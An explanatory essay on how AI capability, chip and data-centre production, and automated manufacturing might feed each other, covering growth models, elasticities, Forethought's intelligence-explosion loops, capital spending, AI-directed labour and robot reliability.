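# Feedback between AI capability and automated physical production

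## Two kinds of growth and what it means for them to feed each other

Artificial intelligence depends on heavy industry. Training a large AI model requires chips made in some of the most complicated factories in the world, along with buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. Some researchers now argue that industry will also come to depend on AI. They expect AI systems to design factories, direct their workers and eventually operate the machines that replace those workers. A larger industrial base would then lead to better AI, which would in turn expand the industrial base further.

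An arrangement in which what a process produces becomes an input to the same process later is a feedback loop. This one has four links:

1. Industry makes compute, the hardware (and the calculations it performs) that developers use to train and run AI systems.
2. Compute raises AI capability, meaning how wide and hard a range of tasks AI systems can do at a given cost.
3. Capability raises physical output, because AI systems plan, supervise or carry out mining, manufacturing, construction and power generation.
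4. Owners put part of that output back into industry as new power stations, machine tools and chip plants, and these make more compute.

Physical output is the quantity of things an economy makes, counted in tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours or finished machines. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all goods and services produced for final use, so it can rise much more slowly than physical output when machines make goods very cheap.

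The four-link loop contains two shorter loops. In the first, AI systems can help write better AI software for existing chips. If this process feeds on itself fast enough, it is usually called an intelligence explosion. In the second, machines can make more machines without any improvement in AI, once they no longer need people to run them.

The loop also has a financial version. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how more capable AI raises output, which pays for more compute. They add that "output" can mean one AI firm's revenue, and that at this scale the effect is plainly happening already. A firm with better models earns more and buys more chips. But a rival might otherwise have bought those chips, so the world's total compute grows only if someone builds the plants to make more.

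### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the argument, which does not involve AI, is the mathematician John von Neumann's 1937 model of an economy that makes every good out of other goods. He showed that there is a maximum rate at which the output of all goods can grow in step. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out this result in modern notation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965), the statistician I.J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would follow.

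The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), added machines that can take over human jobs to a standard growth model and calculated how much faster the economy would grow. In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman traced a path from AI on servers to AI-directed workers, converted car plants and robots, and asked how long a set of computers, robots and factories would take to produce another set like itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), named the physical side the "industrial explosion" and pointed out that it would feed back into the intelligence explosion by adding energy and compute. Damon Binder, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), applied von Neumann's method to the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys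 from every other, and estimated that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

### Why labour has been the brake

A construction firm can order more excavators, but drivers take about two decades to grow up and more time to train. Their number rises with the population, which grows at 1.5% a year in Hanson's model. People have to run the machines, so however cheap machines become, an extra one will eventually stand idle because everyone who could use it is busy with another.

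Binder uses this to explain how rich countries spend what they make. More factories would be of little use to the United States today, because nobody would be free to staff them. So the country consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, leaving very little to expand the industrial base.

Now suppose that robots and AI systems can do all the work. Robot bodies, made of metal, motors, batteries and electronics, are manufactured products, and so are the chips that control them. The economy can therefore manufacture its own workers along with everything else, and the limit on growth is how quickly the whole stock of equipment can make another stock of the same size.

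Economists' standard objection is that a country at the frontier of technology can keep growing only as fast as new ideas arrive. Binder replies that this prediction assumes workers can't be manufactured. If they can be, the economy can grow by building more of them, without new ideas. The reply seems right, but it depends entirely on the assumption of full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer technical series behind the essay, concedes that the usual forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, and that this forecast may be correct.

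### A loop can exist without making growth accelerate

Writers on the subject often conflate the claims that the feedback loop exists, that it makes growth faster, and that it makes growth accelerate. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

The existence of a feedback loop does not determine how growth will behave. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably feed back on themselves in some way, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the familiar example of better computer chips powering better tools for designing chips. Some version of the loop is already running for AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites reports from AI companies that their own systems speed up their research. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the arrows in a diagram of such a loop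 mark possible contributions, and a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". An AI system may improve at tasks in general but not at the particular step that holds research up.

Saying that the loop makes growth faster means that the growth rate rises to a new level. Doubling times make the size of that rise easier to grasp. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* per year doubles every 0.69/*g* years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 3% a year, that is 23 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* computes rates of 0.59 and 0.95 a year for an automated economy at two intensities of factory use, which correspond to doubling times of 1.2 years and about 9 months. Because continuous growth compounds at every moment, a rate of 0.69 raises output by 100% over the year, not 69%.

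Hanson's model shows how a jump of this kind can come about. In steady growth, output in the model grows at the rate

*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computers get cheaper. The Greek letters are the weights in production of labour (*α*), of computers (*γ*) and of all other capital (*β*). Hanson sets *a* at 1% and *h* at 1.5%, and has computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 0.35. With weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital, the top line comes to 0.0207 and the bottom line to 0.48. Growth is 4.3% a year and output doubles every 16 years, about what the world economy has been used to.

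If computers do the jobs people did, labour's weight of 0.25 passes to computers, raising their weight to 0.27. The numerator rises to 0.104 because the slow human term drops out and the fast-falling price of computers counts for far more. The denominator shrinks to 0.23 because the economy can now make more of what production needs. Growth comes to 45% a year, with a doubling time of 18 months.

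The exact figure is not very reliable, because Hanson assumes that equipment never wears out and that new capital is ready as soon as someone pays for it. Both assumptions make growth look faster. The assumption about computer prices has held up better. Forethought estimates that calculations per dollar on AI chips double roughly every two years.

Growth in this model rises to 45% and stays there, because computers get cheaper at a fixed pace set outside the model. Nothing in the economy can speed up that pace. Someone living through the transition would see growth accelerate for some years and might well mistake the move from one steady rate to another for a runaway process.

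Acceleration in the stricter sense means that the growth rate keeps rising, and it is self-sustaining if this happens without any increase in inputs from outside the loop. Hanson produces it by changing one assumption, so that technology improves with experience and both general technology and computer prices depend on how much the economy has produced so far. The model can still reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. But when the weight of human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady rate and growth accelerates without end. A model this sensitive to a change of one percentage point is a poor forecasting tool, and Hanson used the version without learning for the main results. The version with learning still shows how much growth depends on whether technology responds to production.

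### Elasticity and the three regimes

Elasticity distinguishes these cases. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If output varies as the square root of an input, the elasticity is 0.5, so 1% more input gives about 0.5% more output, and doubling the input gives 41% more.

In a feedback loop, the relevant elasticity is the percentage by which the yearly addition to a stock, such as machines, rises when the stock is 1% larger. Cunningham and colleagues call this the total elasticity when it includes every route by which the stock affects its own growth, and they distinguish three regimes. If it is below one, the addition rises by a smaller percentage than the stock, so the growth rate falls as the stock grows. If it is exactly one, both rise by the same percentage and the growth rate is constant. If it is above one, the addition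 rises by a larger percentage than the stock, so the growth rate increases.

An invented example gives a sense of the difference. Each stock below starts out growing at 10% a year.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate once the stock is 4 times as large | Growth rate once it is 16 times as large | Years taken by each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2.5% | 0.6% | 10, 20, 40, 80 |
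| 0.5 | 5% | 2.5% | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6, 23.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6.9 each time |
| 1.5 | 20% | 40% | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.1 |

The stock takes 150 years to grow sixteenfold with no feedback and 60 years with an elasticity of 0.5. So a weak feedback loop makes the stock much larger in the long run, even though its growth rate falls throughout.

In the last row, the stock would become infinite after 20 years. A stock of machines can't be infinite, so the elasticity has to drop before then. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for AI capability that goes to infinity in finite time, while most writers use it loosely for very rapid improvement. They also stress that an elasticity above one today may later fall to one or below, in which case the acceleration would be temporary.

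The elasticity depends on whether labour is automated. With a fixed workforce, doubling the machinery less than doubles output, so the elasticity is below one. (The weight of 0.5 on ordinary capital in Hanson's model is an elasticity of this kind.) If the workforce is automated and technology stays fixed, doubling everything, including the robots, doubles output, so the elasticity is one, at least while raw materials hold out. A self-described rough research note from Forethought reaches the same conclusion: with constant robot technology the growth rate is constant, and if robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Automation by itself therefore supports the claim that growth gets faster, but for growth to keep accelerating, technology has to keep improving as the stock of machines expands.

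More capable AI is the obvious source of that improvement, but the history of research gives some reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from farming to semiconductors that find that, with a fixed research workforce, the elasticity of new technology to existing technology is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also too low to produce acceleration without help from another feedback loop.

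Whether the four-link loop could be that further loop depends on the strength of its links. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so four links of 0.9 give about 0.66, and one link of 0.1 drags the whole loop down however strong the others are. Separate routes from the same stock add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% more industry raises output by 0.6% directly. Suppose it also gives 1% more compute, that the elasticity of capability to compute is 0.5 and that of output to capability is 0.6. The route through AI then contributes 1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If owners reinvest a constant share of output, the total is 0.9 and growth slows down. Raise the last elasticity from 0.6 to 0.9 and the total becomes 1.05, enough for acceleration, though neither route comes near one by itself. (The sum treats industry as the only thing that accumulates; when algorithms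 and compute build up at their own pace, the condition for joint acceleration is more complicated.)

Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of unit does not change the product. A scale that makes capability look more responsive to compute makes output look less responsive to capability by the same factor.

There is more theory about these loops than measurement. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation for the software loop alone and find it too weak at present for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently getting stronger. They leave out the economic loops, partly because those are slower. Including them would require five more elasticities, and they find little direct evidence for one of these, the response of economic output to AI capability.

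## How chips, factories and electricity make AI more capable

AI chips are made in fabrication plants, or fabs, where machines print billions of transistors onto silicon discs layer by layer. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest layers. Each processor needs fast memory beside it so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Data-centre builders then connect tens or hundreds of thousands of processors and supply them with cooling and electricity. A shortage of any of these can leave some of the others unused.

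The largest data centres can draw more power than a big city. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, a site that Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses. The computing hardware there could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with 946 at SpaceX's Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order at the top is uncertain. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

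Power is only a rough guide to compute, because chips differ in how much computation they do per watt. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any site in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Better chips account for some of this growth, since Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 49% more performance each year. Buyers must also be raising their spending on chips by roughly 70% a year (2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7).

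### How AI revenue pays for more chips

Customers pay developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to use their models, and the developers spend much of that money on compute. Both companies rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The cloud companies buy chips and build data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in the whole of 2023.

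The cloud companies' own spending is far larger. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of five companies at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which leaves out SpaceX, counts over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. That growth is somewhat faster than the 70% above, though capital spending also covers land, buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

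AI revenue does not cover these sums. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects from January to September. All their businesses together, including advertising and retail, generated $542.9 billion in cash over the same period. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reporting used by Epoch AI.

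Investors fund compute now because they expect revenue later, so compute can grow faster than AI revenue for a while. That growth could stop if investors change their minds. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had argued from Anthropic's build-out that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right, since one company can cut spending while the others continue.

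Rapid spending growth is harder to sustain over a longer period. The four largest companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If that grew by 70% a year, it would pass $10 trillion in 2031, about a third of what the US economy now produces in a year. Spending that much would be affordable only if AI greatly raised output across the economy.

### Shortages and construction lags

More money does not always buy more compute. Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in 2026 partly because it expected to pay more for components, as chips and memory became more expensive, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Some of the extra spending therefore bought the same hardware at a higher price. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the specialised memory that AI processors use, and they need new fabs to make much more. Microsoft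 lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald notes.

The construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capacity and the start of production. Epoch AI estimates that it is about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre. Fabs usually take longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Chipmakers can avoid some of the wait by switching existing production lines from phone and computer chips to AI chips, but this works only until AI takes most of the output. After that, compute can grow only as fast as new fabs open and chips improve.

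Electricity can also delay a new site, because the site needs a grid connection that can carry its load, and the wait for one may be longer than the time needed to construct the building. Musk's company brought in gas turbines at Memphis instead of waiting for the grid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before they met power and other limits. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and at that pace it would reach those limits in under six years.

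### Training, experiments and running copies

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal parameters to fit very large amounts of data. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. A run of that size would take about five months on a hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020.

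Training compute has grown about twice as fast as chip sales have lately. Developers managed this partly by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the duration of the largest runs has grown about 40% a year, and expects this growth to end around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's AI chips, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably already had almost a quarter of them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies had just under 4 million H100-equivalents out of about 16 million. Taking over all the others would give them a one-time fourfold increase in compute, whereas the compute used for frontier training has grown by more than that every year. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in training compute will have to slow towards the growth rate of chip supply.

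Researchers also use compute to test new methods on small models before trying them in an expensive training run, so more hardware can lead to better software as well as bigger models.

The remaining compute goes to inference, which is running models after training. With more inference compute, a developer can run more copies of a model or let each copy work on a problem for longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year and the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold. In practice, developers use much of this gain to run more capable models instead. The paper argues that 25-fold is therefore a cautious estimate of how much total AI research effort could grow each year, since developers would choose better models only when those were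 worth more than extra copies.

Those figures were for early 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand seems to be growing even faster. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla informally estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the supply of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. If that is roughly right, AI systems that do research are competing with paying customers for chips.

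### Three loops through AI development

So far, people have done most of the work of improving AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill ask what would happen if AI systems did this work, and distinguish three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI systems do | Main time lag | Possible gain before physical limits | Odds that it sustains acceleration alone |
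|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new model, less for fine-tuning | 10¹²-fold | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Do the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into fabs and print a stock of chips | 10⁶-fold | About 65% |
| Chip production | Direct robots that mine materials and build and run fabs | Years to build new fabs | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth | About 80% |

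The gains are in effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. A step between generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, corresponds to roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If the past relation between compute and capability holds, the software loop therefore has room for about four such steps.

Only the chip production loop needs automated physical production. The chip technology loop gets more compute from the same number of fabs. AI systems could in principle do the thinking this requires without robots, but people would still have to run the experiments and install the equipment.

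Forethought expects AI systems to take over this work in the order shown in the table. Software research comes first because AI companies can observe their own researchers, generate their own training data, and test new code within minutes or days. Chip research comes later because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and the experiments must be done physically. Chip production comes last because it needs robots that can do a very wide range of jobs, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

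The lags also vary a good deal within each loop. A fab can often start printing a new chip design without delay, but a new kind of lithography machine has to be built and installed first. The paper argues that the quick steps will improve AI first, and better AI will then shorten the slow ones. This is plausible where the delay comes from design or planning, but less so where it comes from building and testing large machines.

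### What the odds rest on

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains where the percentages come from. For each loop, it estimates *r*, the number of times the output doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, *r* works like the total elasticity described earlier, and progress accelerates if *r* is above one.

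The software estimate is based on the history of algorithms. Epoch AI estimates *r* at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for a group of problem-solving programs. These figures measure only how much less compute a program needs for the same result. Better software also makes new abilities possible, which raises *r*, while a shortage of compute for experiments lowers it. Davidson and Houlden, whom the note cites, settle on 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range extends well below and well above one, so odds of 50% mean little more than that nobody knows. Cunningham and colleagues find the software loop too weak at present.

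For chip technology, the history of computing hardware gives a much higher starting point. Each doubling of all research inputs came with about five doublings of performance per dollar. The note then makes a series of adjustments:

- It assumes that human thinking made up 60% of those inputs, which brings *r* down to 3.
- It doubles this to 6, because better chips also allow more capable models.
- It lowers the result to 4, because improvements get harder to find.
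- It takes off a further, unstated amount in deference to experts who think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits.

After the adjustments, the figure is "comfortably above 1". The starting figure comes from data, but the adjustments are mostly guesses. The 60% step assumes that more thinking can partly make up for a lack of laboratory equipment. If it can't, a shortage of equipment will limit research no matter how many AI engineers there are.

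The 80% for chip production comes from an argument, not a measurement. As explained earlier, full automation with fixed technology gives an elasticity of one, and any improvement in robot technology raises *r* further. The note argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. But the estimate assumes that machines already do everything from mining to running the fab, so it is the chance of acceleration once full automation has happened and doesn't account for how likely full automation is.

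Forethought adds the *r* values of loops that run at the same time, and estimates about a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. If the loops succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's lower figures make sense because the loops share weaknesses. For example, if extra compute adds little to intelligence, both chip loops are weaker.

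All these numbers leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and Forethought calls them very rough. The ranking seems more reliable than the percentages. The loop ranked most likely to accelerate also has the longest lag and will probably start last, which weakens the case for fast acceleration.

### What AI contributes to chips so far

Google says that its AlphaChip system has laid out blocks of circuitry on several generations of its own AI chips. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce the method reported that conventional layout software often did as well or better, but Google disputes how they ran the test. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests computer programs, had simplified a circuit in a forthcoming chip. It also said that faster code from AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, which the company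 measured on its own system. Chip manufacturers use machine learning in their factories to find defects and adjust equipment, but they publish few figures that outsiders can check.

If AI were already speeding up chip design a great deal, performance per dollar should be rising faster. It has improved by 49% a year since 2023, compared with the roughly 35% a year that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites for earlier years. But Epoch AI shows that nearly all of this improvement came after the middle of 2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Before that, it was almost flat. A new product generation explains this pattern without any help from AI, although a contribution of a few per cent from AI would be too small to see in these figures.

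### If software runs ahead of hardware

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think factories will hardly matter to it, at least at first. They expect AI systems to improve their own software quickly enough to reach very high capability on existing chips.

AI software has improved quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, while a faster and better-scoring model cost about $0.04 in early 2025, a 500-fold drop. At their recent rate of improvement, better chips would explain only about a threefold drop. Changes in profit margins may have contributed, but more efficient models must account for most of the rest. AI companies are also using AI heavily in their own research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

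Heavy use does not show that the loop sustains itself. The same paper gives the example of the photocopier, which must have saved time for the people designing the next photocopier but did not set off an explosion in photocopying. Software research also needs compute for experiments. Past gains in software came while compute was growing very fast, so they are weak evidence of how far researchers would get with a fixed stock of chips.

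In both of the paper's scenarios for the next decade, training compute grows 10,000-fold. Without a software loop, algorithms become about 1,000 times as efficient, so hardware contributes more than software. With a strong software loop, they become a billion times as efficient, and hardware contributes much less than software.

Forethought describes three ways AI progress could accelerate. In the gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip technology are together too weak to cause acceleration, and AI progress speeds up only as machines build more fabs. In the bumpy scenario, a rapid burst of software progress fades after about a thousandfold gain, and further acceleration requires better chips or more of them. In the rapid scenario, software progress first produces a gain in AI capability of a millionfold or more within months.

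The software-first view is probably right about the order of events, because software has the shortest lag and AI companies are already automating that work. It is a much weaker argument for ignoring hardware. In the gradual and bumpy scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. In the rapid scenario, AI that can redesign chip factories arrives before anyone has built the factories, and it is unclear how much it can shorten the years they take to build.

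## How more capable AI raises physical output

An AI system can raise physical output without a robot by telling people what to do. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI systems to begin by directing human workers, which takes only better thinking, and expect AI-controlled robots to replace those workers later.

### AI directing human workers

In this first stage, manual workers wear a camera and a microphone, or perhaps just a phone. An AI system watches each job and advises the worker in real time. It also compares thousands of recorded jobs to find better ways of running whole factories, and on a large building project it changes the plan when a crew or a delivery is late. Many office workers move into manual work after AI takes over their old jobs. Davidson and Hadshar say this could spread quickly in principle, though people would have to adapt and regulators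 would have to allow it. They don't claim that it would be good for the workers, who might lose some of their freedom.

By one estimate, physical output would rise about tenfold. In this estimate, individual workers become about twice as productive, better management makes firms and other organisations about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles. Multiplying these gives 12, which is rounded to 10.

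The figure for individual workers comes mainly from studies of how much output varies between people in the same firm. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times as much as the average worker, so one three standard deviations above it would produce 1.6 times as much. Another study gives 1.9 times. If ability follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is that good. A factor of 2 assumes that AI can lift nearly everyone to the level of the best person in a large factory, or slightly beyond. Good advice can correct a clumsy technique or save a wasted trip to the storeroom, but it can't supply strength, stamina or years of practice. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but pay varies with region and employer as well as skill. A factor of about 1.5 seems easier to defend.

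The estimate for organisations uses studies of productivity differences between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the mean produces between 1.7 and 3.7 times as much as an average one from the same inputs. The estimate stops at two standard deviations because AI without good robots can do little about old equipment. But the differences between firms already include differences in equipment, and productive firms also tend to employ productive people, so part of this gain has already been counted under individual workers. These studies also usually measure output in money, so a firm with a famous brand looks more productive than one that makes the same goods and sells them for less.

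Closing the gap between average and leading firms with AI is also a one-time gain. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lists it among the gains available to an economy that has already automated its labour, so a forecast that also includes it before automation would double-count it.

Davidson and Hadshar say the number of manual workers "could easily" double, but they cite no source. A doubling is plausible in a rich country, where desk jobs are common, but would be harder to achieve where most people already do manual work.

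### Whether the factors multiply

Even if all three factors are right, multiplying them assumes that machinery and materials never run short. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists can hire ten more machinists, start a night shift and make nearly twice as much. A steel mill or chip fab that already runs day and night would gain little from more workers.

If labour increases while machinery stays fixed, output rises less than proportionally. Economists commonly estimate the rise using the elasticity of output to labour, which they often set at about 0.6 because wages make up roughly 60% of income in rich countries. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times as much labour, so output rises by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3.

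Better organisation is harder to classify. If it makes both machines and people more productive, output increases by the full factor of the improvement, but if it only makes labour more effective, the same shortage of machines limits the gain.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's factors, no shortage of machinery | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12-fold |
| Same factors, fixed machinery, organisation improves the use of machines too | 3 × 4^0.6 | 6.9-fold |
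| Same factors, fixed machinery, organisation improves only labour | 12^0.6 | 4.4-fold |
| Workers 1.5 times and organisations 1.7 times as productive, twice as many workers, fixed machinery | 1.7 × 3^0.6 | 3.3-fold |

All four rows assume that the supply of materials keeps up. AI might save a little steel by reducing scrap, but making seven times as many car doors would still take almost seven times as much. AI would also help mines and smelters, but many already run continuously with few workers, so they would gain the least from better direction of labour.

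With about the same stock of machinery, output therefore looks more likely to rise three- to fivefold than tenfold. The stock would soon grow, since some of the extra output would be machine tools and power stations. An economy could approach ten times today's output after years of investment, but probably not just by giving workers earpieces.

The gain can happen only once, however large it is, because people can work only so efficiently and nobody can manufacture more of them. It could still matter a great deal to the feedback loop, because AI companies could get new data centres and fabs sooner if construction crews and equipment makers produced three times as much.

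### From remote work to physical work

Binder argues that an AI system able to do people's desk jobs would soon be able to do their physical jobs too. His argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do every job that a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost.
2. Remote jobs, taken together, require real-time control, spatial reasoning, prediction of how objects behave, and learning on the job. Binder's examples are mechanical engineering and animation.
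3. A system with these skills can operate machinery, provided that the machinery has suitable motors and grippers.
4. Such machinery exists already or is fairly easy to build.

The evidence is best for the last premise. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. Since the late 1940s, human operators have instead controlled some machines remotely, first to handle radioactive material and later to build structures underwater and perform surgery. In all these cases the machine could do skilled work once something competent controlled it. But a person couldn't safely or easily be present for most of these jobs, so customers accepted slow, expensive equipment. These cases are weaker evidence on whether a robot hand can survive millions of cheap,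 fast movements on an assembly line.

It is less certain that AI with remote skills will also be able to control machines. A robot must react within a fraction of a second when a bracket slips, whereas a mechanical engineer can spend an hour working out how the bracket will bend. Binder notes that large language models now provide high-level control of robots, while systems trained on recordings of people operating machines provide the fine movements, which suggests that skill at office work does not automatically bring manual skill.

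One reply is that operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI system that can do literally every remote job can do this one. This makes the argument valid but requires a much stronger first premise, because AI could take over nearly all office work years before it could match a skilled operator of a remote-controlled robot arm.

A better reply starts from AI systems that can do the work of robotics engineers. These systems could design and train a small, fast controller to move a robot arm, much as engineers do now, instead of moving it themselves. The argument then depends on how quickly AI engineers could solve the remaining problems, rather than on any similarity between animation and plumbing. Several of those problems require physical testing as well as thought.

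### Data, touch and reliability

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody has recorded the movements and forces of manual work on a similar scale. Forethought gives the cost of gathering such data as one reason to expect physical tasks to be automated later than cognitive ones. A robot also has to practise in real time and may break things. Simulated practice avoids these problems, but simulators are less reliable for cloth, cables and other things that change shape.

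AI-directed human labour might reduce this problem. If millions of workers wore cameras, AI companies would have a detailed record of how people do manual jobs, including how they recover from mistakes. Video would still not show how hard workers grip a part or when they feel it click into place.

Binder thinks machines can manage with little sense of touch. He points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Their work shows that intelligence can make up for a crude gripper, although many hook users also have a natural hand. Farming and welding also allow more room for error than pushing a small connector into a circuit board.

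In *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, Fang, Tao and Li (2026) estimate that robots' coverage in electronics assembly is about 95% for picking up and placing rigid components, but only 30–50% for flexible cables, very tight connectors and insertions that need controlled force. All three authors are affiliated with a robotics firm, LeTau, and the figures are not measurements from factories. The difference between the two kinds of work is more believable than the exact percentages. Touch also matters in food processing, clothing manufacture and the packaging of medicines.

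Manufacturers could avoid some of these difficulties by redesigning the work. As Binder says, production needs dexterity today partly because engineers designed it for human hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill if the drill is part of its arm, and a product can be designed with fewer loose cables. But redesign takes time, and it helps least in repair and construction, where workers have to work with what others have built.

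Reliability is harder to fake with a good demonstration. Suppose that a production line has 50 stations, that each one succeeds with probability *ρ*, and that failures are independent. The chance of a complete run without a failure is *ρ*^50. Fang and colleagues work this out for three levels of reliability:

| Success rate at each station | Runs of the whole line without a failure |
|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% |
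| 99.9% | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

If each robot on a line of 50 succeeds 99% of the time, the line would fail in about two runs out of five and need people standing by. If each robot succeeds 99.99% of the time, the authors expect that staff elsewhere could handle the failures.

The calculation assumes that a mistake at any station makes the whole run fail. If each station detects and corrects 90% of its own mistakes in time, a success rate of 99% is effectively 99.9%, and 95% of runs succeed. Detecting and correcting mistakes can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in mistakes. Human workers do this constantly, which is one reason factories still employ so many of them. Fang and colleagues say that a modern car plant with 1,000 robots still has 3,000 to 5,000 human workers.

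### Robots in factories in 2026

The most common factory robot is still a programmed arm. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. The stock has more than doubled in seven years, close to the six years that Forethought gave for the previous doubling. At 9% a year, the next doubling would take eight years.

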